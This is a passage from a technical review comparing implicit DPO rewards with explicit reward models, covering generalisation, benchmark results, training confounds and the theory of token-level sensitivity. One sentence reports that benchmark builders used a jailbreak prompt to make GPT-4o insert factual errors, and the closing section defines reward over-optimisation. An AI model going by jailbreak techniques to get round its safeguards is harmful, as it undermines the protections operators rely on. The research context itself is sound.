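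The strongest evidence that the implicit reward lowers scores is the comparison of two Tülu 3 8B models in *RMGAP*. They share a backbone, and the explicit reward model scores 7.3 points higher than the DPO model. An explicit Skywork model from the same Llama 3.1 8B family leads the DPO model by 12.6 points, but 5.3 of those points separate the two explicit models, so the implicit reward can't account for them. It might account for the other 7.3, at least for requests about style. But *RMGAP* doesn't establish that the two Tülu models were trained on the same preference pairs, and one comparison is thin evidence for a general rule. Isolating the effect of the reward's form requires models trained on the same data, a comparison that RM-Bench includes.

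## Reward accuracy when both kinds are trained on the same data

Two studies compared implicit and explicit rewards learned from the same preference pairs and reached opposite conclusions. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found explicit reward models about 3 points more accurate on unfamiliar data. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found implicit rewards 2 to 5 points more accurate. The first result is the better guide to reward models in general, because Lin and colleagues tuned both kinds of model and repeated their training runs. In *RM-Bench*, most of the implicit reward's lead comes from one type of question, and the explicit models may have had too little training.

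### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

Lin and colleagues started from three instruction-tuned models and turned each into an explicit reward model and a DPO model. They trained on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, a dataset in which users compare two chatbots' replies. Each trained model then faced held-out pairs from its own dataset and pairs from five others. These were the two remaining training datasets plus Nectar (chatbot responses with GPT-4's rankings), WebGPT (answers to questions, written with the help of web search) and a set of summaries. The accuracies are averages over three random seeds:

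| Model | Training data | Familiar: explicit | Familiar: implicit | Unfamiliar: explicit | Unfamiliar: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3% | 74.6% | 62.2% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 64.1% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1% | 81.2% | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7% | 75.3% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
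| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5% | 79.9% | 69.0% | 67.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8% | 81.1% | 64.6% | 62.6% |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 70.7% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6% | 81.7% | 69.2% | 66.4% |

Explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons, and the average difference over the nine rows was less than 0.1 points. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. Lin and colleagues report a mean gap of 3 points there and a maximum of 7. Compared with familiar data, accuracy fell by an average of about 10 points for explicit models and about 13 for implicit ones.

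Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset is therefore a bad way to choose between the two kinds of reward model. The clearest example is Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, whose implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit reward model on HH-RLHF but 2.0 points less accurate on other datasets.

The evidence for the explicit model's lead is weaker in some cases. For Gemma-7B trained on Arena, the lead was 1.0 point, while the explicit model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across seeds. The paper gives results for individual test sets only for Gemma-2B, where the explicit model led in 11 of 15 cases. The exceptions include the Arena-trained model on UltraFeedback and Nectar, where the implicit reward led by about 1 point. The explicit model's average lead across these individual results is 2.1 points, smaller than the 3.7 in the table above for Gemma-2B.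 The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Lin and colleagues also tried to separate two kinds of distribution shift, using Gemma-2B. To shift the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. To shift the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's validation prompts but had two Llama 3 8B models write new responses, which GPT-4 labelled. The explicit model was more accurate in both tests. The first test changed the responses as well as the prompts, since a summary of a news article reads differently from a summary of a Reddit post.

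Poor tuning of DPO probably doesn't explain the result. Lin and colleagues tried several learning rates and up to three passes through the data for both kinds, and three values of beta for DPO. They kept the settings that did best on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which were one pass for explicit models and two passes with a beta of 0.03 for DPO. For Gemma-7B, accuracy across the settings they list ranged from 80.0% to 81.4% for the explicit model and from 78.1% to 80.5% for the implicit reward. However, the settings that work best on familiar data may not be best on unfamiliar data. The second pass may have fitted the DPO models more closely to their own dataset, and the paper doesn't report how DPO models trained for one pass do on other datasets.

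### Labelling new responses

A reward model also has to deal with unfamiliar text in *iterative DPO*, where a policy writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains the policy on those labels. Lin and colleagues ran this with a Gemma-2B model that had already gone through DPO on UltraFeedback. In each round the policy wrote eight responses per prompt. The highest-scoring one became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, corrected for length:

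| Source of labels | Original model | After first DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The explicit labels added 3.8 points to the first DPO model's win rate, and the implicit labels added 1.0, almost all in the first round. These results come from one small model on one benchmark, and the paper doesn't report the spread across seeds.

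Greater accuracy is only one possible reason for the difference. The implicit reward came from the same DPO model that started the rounds, so it shared that policy's mistakes. A separately trained model makes different mistakes, so it might help even if it were no more accurate.

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that separates these two explanations. The method collects a few true labels for the policy's latest responses, trains a labeller on them, and uses that labeller to label many more responses for DPO. The experiment compared three labellers: an explicit reward model, a separate DPO model trained on the same true labels, and the policy itself. It used artificial tasks in which a formula gives the true reward, such as the number of different nouns in a 50-token text.

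The explicit model and the separate DPO model did about equally well. The policy that labelled its own responses failed to converge on the noun task and on arithmetic, and did poorly on a task that rewards using words from a list. So keeping the labeller separate from the policy mattered more than the kind of reward it used, at least for these models, which had only 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Self-labelling did best on the remaining task, where the true reward is a large model's log-probability minus a small model's, the same form as the implicit reward.

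Singhal and colleagues also tested how accurate the two kinds of labeller remain as the policy changes. Both were equally accurate on held-out pairs like their training data. On responses from slightly later in the policy's training, the explicit models scored 57%, 53% and 48% on three tasks, and the DPO models scored 56%, 44% and 41%. After training on 50 new pairs, the explicit models reached 60%, 55% and 56%, but the DPO models did not improve. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' result, but it is weak evidence. Each test set had 250 pairs, so every figure has a standard error of about 3 points, and Singhal and colleagues call the results inconclusive. The DPO models may also just have needed a higher learning rate to learn from the 50 pairs.

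### The opposite result on RM-Bench

Liu and colleagues compared existing 13-billion-parameter models from the Tülu 2.5 family. For each of four preference datasets, the family has a DPO model and an explicit reward model, both trained from Tülu 2 13B. Tülu 2 13B is therefore the reference model to use for the DPO models, whereas the right choice is often unclear for released DPO models.

RM-Bench tests whether a model can tell a correct answer from a subtly wrong one. In most domains GPT-4o wrote both answers, so a model can't succeed by recognising the stronger writer. For the Chat questions, Liu and colleagues used a jailbreak prompt to make GPT-4o insert a factual error into a correct answer. One wrong answer says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement instead of superposition. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and kept one right and one wrong. For safety, they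 paired refusals with compliant answers.

Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. That gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in the three normal pairs, the right answer is more elaborate in the three easy pairs, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in the three hard pairs.

| Training data | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model | DPO without reference model |
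|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1% | 60.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 59.9% | 56.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 58.8% | 54.1% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 57.5% | 52.2% | 47.8% |

The implicit reward was more accurate on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model is responsible, and cite the last column in support. Without the reference model, the DPO models' accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points, to below that of the explicit reward models on every dataset.

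This shows that the implicit reward needs its reference model, as RewardBench had already found, but not that having a reference model is an advantage over an explicit reward model. DPO fits the log-ratio to the labels, so removing the reference model's log-probability leaves a score that DPO never fitted. A better test would be to give the explicit model that log-probability as an extra input and see whether it then matched the implicit reward's accuracy.

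Explicit reward models still top the full leaderboard of 36 models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B leads with 70.1%, though it got only 46.6% of hard pairs right. The best DPO model, SOLAR 10.7B Instruct, is 14th with 64.8%, but it has the highest Chat score of any model, 78.6%, compared with 69.5% for Skywork.

### Where the implicit reward gains its lead

Chat is also where the Tülu DPO models beat their explicit counterparts. The table shows the implicit reward's lead in points:

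| Training data | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.5 | −3.2 | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| StackExchange | +7.6 | −1.1 | +2.3 | +3.1 |
| Nectar | +10.2 | +4.6 | +3.1 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | +13.4 | +1.3 | +0.5 | +5.8 |

Chat supplies 70% of the total lead. Without it, the average lead falls from 3.7 points to 1.5. We can learn little about either kind of reward from maths and code, because all eight models scored between 47.8% and 54.3% there, close to guessing. The Arena-trained DPO model's lead on safety comes from harmless questions, where it was much better at preferring the helpful answer. When the request was dangerous, it preferred the refusal only 34.5% of the time, compared with 47.3% for the explicit model.

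Style bias doesn't account for the implicit reward's lead. On normal pairs, where both answers have the same style, it was ahead by 1.6, 2.7, 8.8 and 6.0 points on the four datasets. The difference was larger still in Chat, where the Arena-trained models got 76.1% and 54.3% of normal pairs right.

Neither kind of reward is consistently less biased. The DPO model trained on HH-RLHF did better on hard pairs (69.6%) than on easy ones (53.6%), so it leaned towards plainer text. The DPO model trained on Nectar got 86.7% of easy pairs right but only 25.4% of hard ones, while the explicit reward model trained on the same data was more balanced, with 61.5% and 45.4%.

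The two studies partly measure different abilities. Lin and colleagues used ordinary preference datasets, where the better response may be more helpful, clearer or more complete. Answering RM-Bench's Chat questions correctly depends on detecting one factual error. A DPO model could be better at detecting such errors but worse at predicting which response people will prefer.

### How the Tülu models were trained

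The explicit Tülu models may also have been weak baselines. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried three values of beta and three learning rates for DPO in pilot runs, then trained for three passes through the data with beta at 0.01. For the explicit models, they took their settings from earlier work and trained for one pass, with 512 pairs in each training step. That gives about 119 steps on three of the four datasets, which had 60,908 pairs each. It gives only 40 steps on Chatbot Arena, which had 20,465 pairs and is the dataset where the explicit model scored furthest below the DPO model.

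Results for another model from the same series suggest that this was too little. Ivison and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter explicit Tülu model, trained on UltraFeedback, averaged 60.2% on the four main sections of RewardBench. Lin and colleagues' explicit Gemma-2B, also trained on UltraFeedback, got 69.4% on the same sections with less than a sixth of the parameters. The Tülu model came last of 36 on RM-Bench, with 47.8%. When Ivison and colleagues used the same recipe on a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs, the overall RewardBench score rose from 61.0% to 79.8%. The extra training steps or the greater variety of data could explain the increase.

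Undertraining isn't proven, though. Gemma is newer than Llama 2, which Tülu 2 is based on, and the two teams used different versions of UltraFeedback. A second pass didn't help Lin and colleagues' explicit Gemma-7B model either. Its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 80.9% at the same learning rate. Neither Ivison and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues trained the explicit Tülu models for longer.

Explicit models with low benchmark scores could still be useful. The UltraFeedback model that came last on RM-Bench raised Tülu 2 13B's average score by 5.8 points when it picked the best of 16 responses. Ivison and colleagues also used the explicit models for reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm traditionally used in RLHF. On every dataset, including all four in the RM-Bench comparison, the PPO policy averaged slightly higher across 11 benchmarks than the DPO policy. Training on fresh responses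 from the policy, as PPO does, may have helped more than the quality of the rewards.

### Training data, chance and size

The choice of training data moves the results in the same direction in both studies. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena are the two datasets they share:

| Test | Trained on HH-RLHF | Trained on Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, unfamiliar data, three models | Explicit ahead by 3.8 | Explicit ahead by 2.0 |
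| Lin and colleagues, RewardBench, Gemma-2B | Explicit ahead by 6.9 | Implicit ahead by 3.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, RM-Bench, Tülu 13B | Implicit ahead by 2.0 | Implicit ahead by 5.3 |

Arena is the better dataset for the implicit reward in every row, and it is also much the smaller of the two. An explicit model has to learn a new output layer, so it may need more data before it becomes more accurate than the implicit one. But two datasets can't establish that, and the D2PO experiment is evidence against it, because explicit models learned faster there from a handful of pairs.

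Chance could explain some of the RM-Bench result. Each Tülu score comes from a single training run, and in Lin and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on unfamiliar data typically varied by up to 1.5 points between seeds. The 2-point lead on HH-RLHF could easily be noise, while the 5-point lead on Arena is less likely to be. If the two kinds were equally good, one would still win all four comparisons one time in eight.

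Model size is another difference, but the evidence on it is mixed. The explicit model's lead on unfamiliar data shrank from 3.7 points for Gemma-2B to 1.4 for Gemma-7B, which might suggest that it would vanish at 13 billion parameters. But the lead was 3.2 points for Mistral-7B, which is about as large as Gemma-7B.

In 2025, Razin and colleagues also trained both kinds on the same data, but their six models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters. They found that explicit reward models do better when familiar responses are reworded, but that implicit rewards do as well or better on new subjects. They attribute the first result to the implicit reward's greater sensitivity to individual tokens. That sensitivity might help implicit rewards on RM-Bench's Chat questions, where a single word can make an answer wrong, but nobody in these studies tested this.

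## Why implicit rewards depend on wording

The implicit reward comes from a policy's probability of writing a response, and Razin and colleagues argue that it is less accurate than an explicit reward model because it depends on the response's exact words. They reject another possible explanation, that DPO gives the network a harder task because writing a good response is usually harder than recognising one, which is all an explicit reward model has to do. Their evidence for the role of wording is strong for paraphrased responses, but their results for translated ones fit the theory poorly.

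### The case that judging is easier than writing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, present the strongest version of the first explanation. Like Shi and colleagues, they proved that RLHF and DPO are equivalent under idealised assumptions if both networks can express the same rewards, but their result holds for any number of preference pairs. They then trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same Pythia models, using the same data on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The explicit reward models predicted held-out preferences better and, once n was large, also picked better summaries in best-of-n sampling.

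Swamy and colleagues think the two kinds of model need different amounts of data, even if both could represent the right answer. They compare the problem to a maze. A model can learn which routes are good from a few comparisons in which a route that reaches the exit beats one that doesn't. A model that walks the maze has to know the best direction in every cell, which takes far more comparisons to learn.

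A DPO policy assigns probabilities one token at a time, and the best probability for each token depends on all the ways the response might end. Even a simple reward can make these probabilities very complicated. For example, checking a finished proof is mechanical, but assigning the best probabilities to the tokens in its first line requires knowing which continuations lead to a valid proof. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, so an explicit reward model could learn a simple reward from data that are too sparse for DPO to learn the matching policy.

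Swamy and colleagues tested this idea on policies. They took a DPO policy, sampled 25 new summaries per prompt, had an explicit reward model rank them, and ran DPO again on the best and worst. This normally improved the policy, even though it added no human labels. If the idea is right, the improvement should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. They made two such cases:

- When they limited summaries to two words, the extra round raised the win rate by only about 1 point.
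- When the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, the extra round brought no improvement. A judge has to know the human summary to measure the overlap, and a writer who knows it can just copy it.

Ordinary summaries seem easy to judge. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries nearly as good as those picked by one as large as the policy.

These results are good evidence that DPO policies do worse because they have to learn directly how to write, but weaker evidence about how well implicit rewards work as scorers. The two-word and word-overlap tests measured the quality of the policies' summaries, so they don't show whether the explicit model's lead in ranking accuracy also disappeared.

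*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper, also attributes the problem to the difficulty of generation. It reports that fitting the DPO objective takes a larger model than fitting an explicit reward, and that large vocabularies with many rare tokens slow DPO's learning.

### A good judge that can't write

Razin and colleagues proved that a policy can have a perfect implicit reward and still almost never write a correct response. Their example is the RLHF-optimal policy for a reward that is $\delta$ for every correct response and 0 for every incorrect one, with any $\delta > 0$. Its implicit reward therefore scores every correct response exactly $\delta$ above every incorrect one.

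The new policy's chance of writing a correct response is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's. With both $\beta$ and $\delta$ at 0.1, that factor is about 2.7. If the reference model writes a correct response once in a billion attempts, the new policy does so at most about three times in a billion, even though its reward accuracy is 100%.

However, the theorem doesn't show that DPO can learn this policy from a limited number of pairs, the difficulty Swamy and colleagues describe. To produce exactly these probabilities one token at a time, the policy would still have to learn how often each unfinished response turns out correct.

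Razin and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but most computer scientists believe that finding one is much harder in general. Each prompt described a network of ten points, the chosen response was a valid cycle, and the rejected response listed the points in an order that didn't form one. The team trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B on 1,000 such pairs.

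On 200 new pairs, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the explicit reward model 98.0%. The DPO policy then attempted each training and test prompt once, 1,200 attempts in all, and never produced a valid cycle. Random guessing would also rarely succeed, because in a network with a single cycle only about one in 180,000 orderings traces it. The policy could therefore still be somewhat better than guessing, but it clearly hadn't learned to solve the problem.

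This is substantial evidence against the idea that implicit rewards are poor because writing is hard. Writing is much harder than judging here, yet the implicit reward did slightly better. But the task may suit token-by-token scoring unusually well. An invalid route contains a step between two unconnected points, and a model can lower the route's score at that step without looking ahead. In an essay, by contrast, whether the opening is good may depend on what comes later.

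Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may explain why DPO policies often write worse than RLHF policies. In their own experiment, an extreme example, DPO produced a model that was excellent at judging answers but wrote useless ones. The argument of Swamy and colleagues therefore still matters when choosing a chatbot.

### How one training pair changes other rewards

To find another explanation, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on one preference pair changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They assumed that training changes only the network's final layer and leaves the hidden representations fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change is

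$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_c} - h_{x,y_r} \big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive weight, larger for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The response gains reward if its representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Its words matter only through that representation. Since hidden representations tend to encode meaning, a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain reward along with the original.

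For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in $\bar y$ with a token in the training responses. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two tokens' contexts by a coefficient. For token $k$ of the new response and token $l$ of a training response $v$, the coefficient is

$$\rho_{k,l} = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \big\langle \pi(\cdot \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}),\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, v_{<l}) \big\rangle$$

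Terms for the chosen response add to the reward, and terms for the rejected response subtract from it. The first part of the coefficient is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two parts are the probabilities of each token in the other's context, and the last measures how similar the two next-token distributions are. The coefficient is positive if the tokens match but can be negative if they differ. It is most likely to be negative when each token would have been a natural choice in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms.

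A made-up example with one-token responses shows the effect. A training pair prefers "yes" to "no", and the policy could also have answered "sure" or "never". The hidden representations of the four complete answers are (1, 0) for "yes", (0.9, 0.3) for "sure", (−1, 0) for "no" and (−0.9, 0.4) for "never". Leaving out the learning rate and other constants, the rewards change as follows:

| | yes | sure | no | never |
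|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Change in explicit reward | +2.0 | +1.8 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Change in implicit reward | +0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

The explicit reward model has learned to give agreement higher rewards. The implicit reward of "sure" has fallen, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and "yes" has gained more than "no" has lost. The implicit reward of "never" has fallen by exactly the same amount, so the implicit reward doesn't distinguish between the two words.

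The workshop paper proposes removing the softmax, the step that turns a network's raw token scores into probabilities. In the formula above, this would leave only the first part of the coefficient. "Sure" would then no longer lose reward when "yes" gains it, but it wouldn't gain any either. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* reports that the change makes the implicit reward more effective, which fits this analysis. But without the softmax, the score is no longer a ratio of probabilities, so the theorem linking each implicit reward to its optimal policy doesn't apply.

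### The theorem on unseen tokens

The tie between "sure" and "never" is one case of a general result. Razin and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an implicit reward model is exactly 50% accurate on responses it never saw in training, no matter how long it trains or how informative the hidden representations are. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs eventually ranks a new pair correctly whenever the max-margin separator does, which is the direction in representation space that separates the chosen and rejected training responses by the widest margin.

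The proof uses the fact that the final layer has a separate list of weights for each token. DPO training changes only the lists for tokens that appear as training responses. Two unseen tokens keep their old weights, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change and their implicit rewards stay equal. An explicit reward model has one list of weights for all responses, so training on one response affects the scores of others.

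The assumptions are strong:

- Hidden representations stay fixed.
- Every training and test response is a single token.
- No test response appears in the training data.
- Both kinds of model can rank all the training pairs correctly.

Ordinary DPO training changes the whole network, so unseen tokens can gain or lose probability relative to one another. Almost all tokens in long test responses also occur somewhere in the training data. The theorem therefore shows one way implicit rewards can fail, but it can't show how large the effect is in practice.

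### Paraphrased answers

In a controlled test of the theory, Razin and colleagues trained all the weights of four models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The 80 training prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen response always agreed, using one of four wordings such as "In my view, the answer is yes". The rejected response always disagreed, as in "My judgement: never". The test used paraphrases of both responses, such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement.

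| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, new prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased, new prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%, so 2% means the implicit reward consistently scored the wrong answer higher. The wording may explain why. Both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected responses in the training data but none of the chosen ones. A reward that depends heavily on individual tokens could have learned to penalise that opening.

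The result shows how badly an implicit reward can fail, but the test is artificial. Agreeing with the statement was always correct, so neither kind of model had to read it. The chosen and rejected responses also used different sentence frames, which gave both kinds of model an easy but misleading cue to learn instead of the meaning. The explicit reward models still made no mistakes.

### Real preference data

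The main experiment used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and, separately, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which pairs correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses and translate them into French and Spanish. The accuracies are averages over the six models and three random seeds:

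| Test set | Trained on UltraFeedback: explicit | Trained on UltraFeedback: implicit | Trained on RewardMATH: explicit | Trained on RewardMATH: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
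| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models averaged 66.5% on the three reworded or translated test sets, against 60.2% for the implicit rewards. On maths and code, the implicit rewards scored higher, at 72.0% against 62.1% for the explicit models.

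Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust than explicit ones to changes in wording. Implicit rewards were less accurate on the reworded responses, but they were already 10.6 points behind on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 6.5 points for explicit rewards and 6.7 for implicit ones. Because the implicit rewards started closer to chance, they lost a larger share of their above-chance accuracy, which supports the theory.

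Dependence on exact tokens doesn't explain the translation results so well. When responses were translated into French, the implicit rewards lost only 3.0 points, compared with 10.7 for the explicit models, even though translation replaces nearly all the words and so should lower a token-dependent score the most. This may be because the implicit reward also depends on features that survive translation, such as length or formatting.

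Razin and colleagues suggest that a mild change of wording also explains the in-distribution gap, since ordinary test responses resemble the training responses in meaning and structure but use different words. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any new response then counts as reworded.

The paraphrases seem sound. In a manual check, 39 of 40 had kept their meaning, and GPT-5 mini flagged only 9 of the full 400 as possibly wrong. But the original labels may partly reflect how well each response was written, and having the same model rewrite both responses could have reduced that difference. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from labels that no longer fit the rewritten responses.

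### Maths and code

The results on maths depend heavily on the training data. On the RewardBench maths pairs, implicit rewards were 22.4 points more accurate than explicit models after training on UltraFeedback, but 47.3 points less accurate after training on RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues treat these pairs as a new subject for the models trained on UltraFeedback and as a change of wording for those trained on RewardMATH. This fits their theory, since the implicit rewards trained on RewardMATH were 97.2% accurate on held-out pairs from that dataset but fell to chance on maths written differently. However, RewardBench and RewardMATH may differ in more than wording.

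Implicit rewards don't always do better on a new subject either. After training on UltraFeedback, implicit and explicit rewards tied on RewardMATH. After training on RewardMATH, both were at or below chance on all four versions of UltraFeedback, so those tests give little reason to prefer either. Code was the only subject where implicit rewards led after both kinds of training, by 7.6 and 13.6 points. The theory explains why explicit models needn't have an advantage on new subjects, but it doesn't explain why implicit rewards should be better at code, which Razin and colleagues leave open.

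They also measured the reward margin, the average size of the difference between two responses' rewards, whichever scored higher. They divided it by the standard deviation of each model's rewards to put all the models on the same scale. Explicit models had the larger average margin in every category:

| Training data | Test category | Explicit margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 1.01 | 0.81 |
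| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Larger margins can make reinforcement learning easier, but they don't imply higher accuracy. On RewardBench maths, the explicit models trained on UltraFeedback ranked barely half the pairs correctly, yet their margin was slightly larger than that of the implicit rewards (1.09 against 1.06).

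### Ruling out other causes

The two kinds of reward model differ in more than their sensitivity to tokens. An explicit reward model uses only the last hidden representation, whereas an implicit one also uses representations from the middle of the response, where the meaning may still be incomplete. To test whether this matters, Razin and colleagues trained an explicit model on the average of all the response's representations. They also trained an implicit reward model with no reference model in its score. Neither change closed the gap. They ran these tests only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where changing the learning rate or beta did not alter the pattern either.

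In summarisation experiments by Swamy and colleagues, training without a reference model improved accuracy on held-out pairs, though not enough to match an explicit reward model. So the reference model may cause part of the gap between implicit and explicit rewards on some data. This doesn't conflict with the large drops on RewardBench that Lambert and colleagues found when they removed the reference model from released DPO models, because those models had been trained with one.

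Razin and colleagues also tested a third kind of reward model. They showed a language model the prompt and response, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Like DPO, this method keeps the layer that produces token probabilities, but it uses the probability of a verdict instead of the probabilities of the response's own words. After training on UltraFeedback, the model was 71.4% accurate on the same dataset, 66.6% on reworded and translated responses, and 61.6% on maths and code. These results are much closer to the explicit reward model's than to the implicit one's, including the weakness on maths and code. The method uses a different loss, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it suggests that the trouble comes from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens rather than from using token probabilities in general.

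### When the same responses recur

Implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the possible responses stay the same. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, proved this for prompts that fall into clusters. Each cluster contains statements that either fit or contradict some trait, such as being risk-averse. All prompts in a cluster share one chosen response and one rejected response, which are single tokens like "Yes" and "No".

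In their analysis, the effect of a training pair on a new pair is proportional to the similarity of the prompts' hidden representations multiplied by a number that depends on the responses. That number is 2 if both pairs have the same chosen and rejected responses, −2 if the two are swapped, and 0 if the pairs have no responses in common. When responses recur, the implicit reward can therefore rank them according to the prompt's meaning. The zero case is the same effect that leaves unseen tokens tied in the theorem of Razin and colleagues, so the two papers describe the same mechanism in opposite cases.

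For $K$ traits and $Q$ training examples per cluster, Im and Li bound the error rate on new prompts by

$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

The bound holds with high probability after a limited amount of training if the clusters are tight and don't share response tokens too often. It is far too loose to use as an estimate, because even with one trait it falls below 100% only at about 5.6 billion examples per cluster, although an appendix gives a tighter version. The experiments are more informative. When Im and Li trained all of Llama-2-7B on 1 to 16 traits, the reward margin on new prompts grew during training, but more slowly with more traits.

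The agree-or-disagree experiment by Razin and colleagues used prompts from the same collection and reproduced both results. The implicit reward was perfectly accurate on new prompts with the original responses, but almost always wrong when the responses were paraphrased. An implicit reward might therefore work well for scoring a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no. A general-purpose reward model has to score responses it has never seen, and Im and Li's result doesn't guarantee that it will do so accurately.

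### Why Lin and colleagues found a different pattern

Yong Lin co-wrote both the 2024 comparison and the 2025 paper with Razin, but the explicit model's advantage appears on different data in each. Lin and colleagues found almost no difference between the explicit and implicit models on familiar data, while the explicit model led by about 3 points on unfamiliar data. Razin and colleagues found that the explicit model led by more than 10 points on familiar UltraFeedback pairs, while the implicit model led on maths and code.

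The results on unfamiliar data are mostly consistent, because the two teams changed different things. In the 2024 paper, much of what changed was who wrote the responses and how, so the wording theory predicts the explicit model's lead. Lin and colleagues list code and reasoning among the uses they didn't cover, and implicit rewards later did well on both.

The disagreement about familiar data is harder to resolve. If ordinary held-out responses count as reworded, the explicit model should have led on them in 2024 as well. Training settings may partly explain the disagreement. Lin and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high for explicit models as for DPO. Razin and colleagues used the same learning rate for both and made five passes through a much smaller sample of UltraFeedback.

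The size of that sample could matter more than the settings. A set of 2,000 pairs contains few ways of expressing each idea, and a reward that depends on exact tokens should need many. More pairs would cover more wordings and might close the gap on familiar data without helping much on text from other sources. That would reconcile the two papers, but the summarisation results of Swamy and colleagues are a reason for doubt. As they reduced the amount of preference data, the win rate of policies trained with an explicit reward model's labels stayed 10 to 12 points above that of ordinary DPO policies. Win rate measures how well a policy writes, not how well a reward ranks responses, so a direct test would have to compare the two kinds of reward on held-out pairs while changing only the number of training pairs.

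## Over-optimisation of implicit and explicit rewards

Over-optimisation occurs when pushing a reward model's score higher makes true quality fall. Reward accuracy is an average over a fixed set of pairs, whereas best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning favour the highest-scoring responses, which may be good or may be overrated by the reward model. Suppose a scorer ranks 99 of 100 responses in the correct order but puts the worst one first. It gets 98% of the 4,950 pairs right, but best-of-100 sampling picks the worst response.

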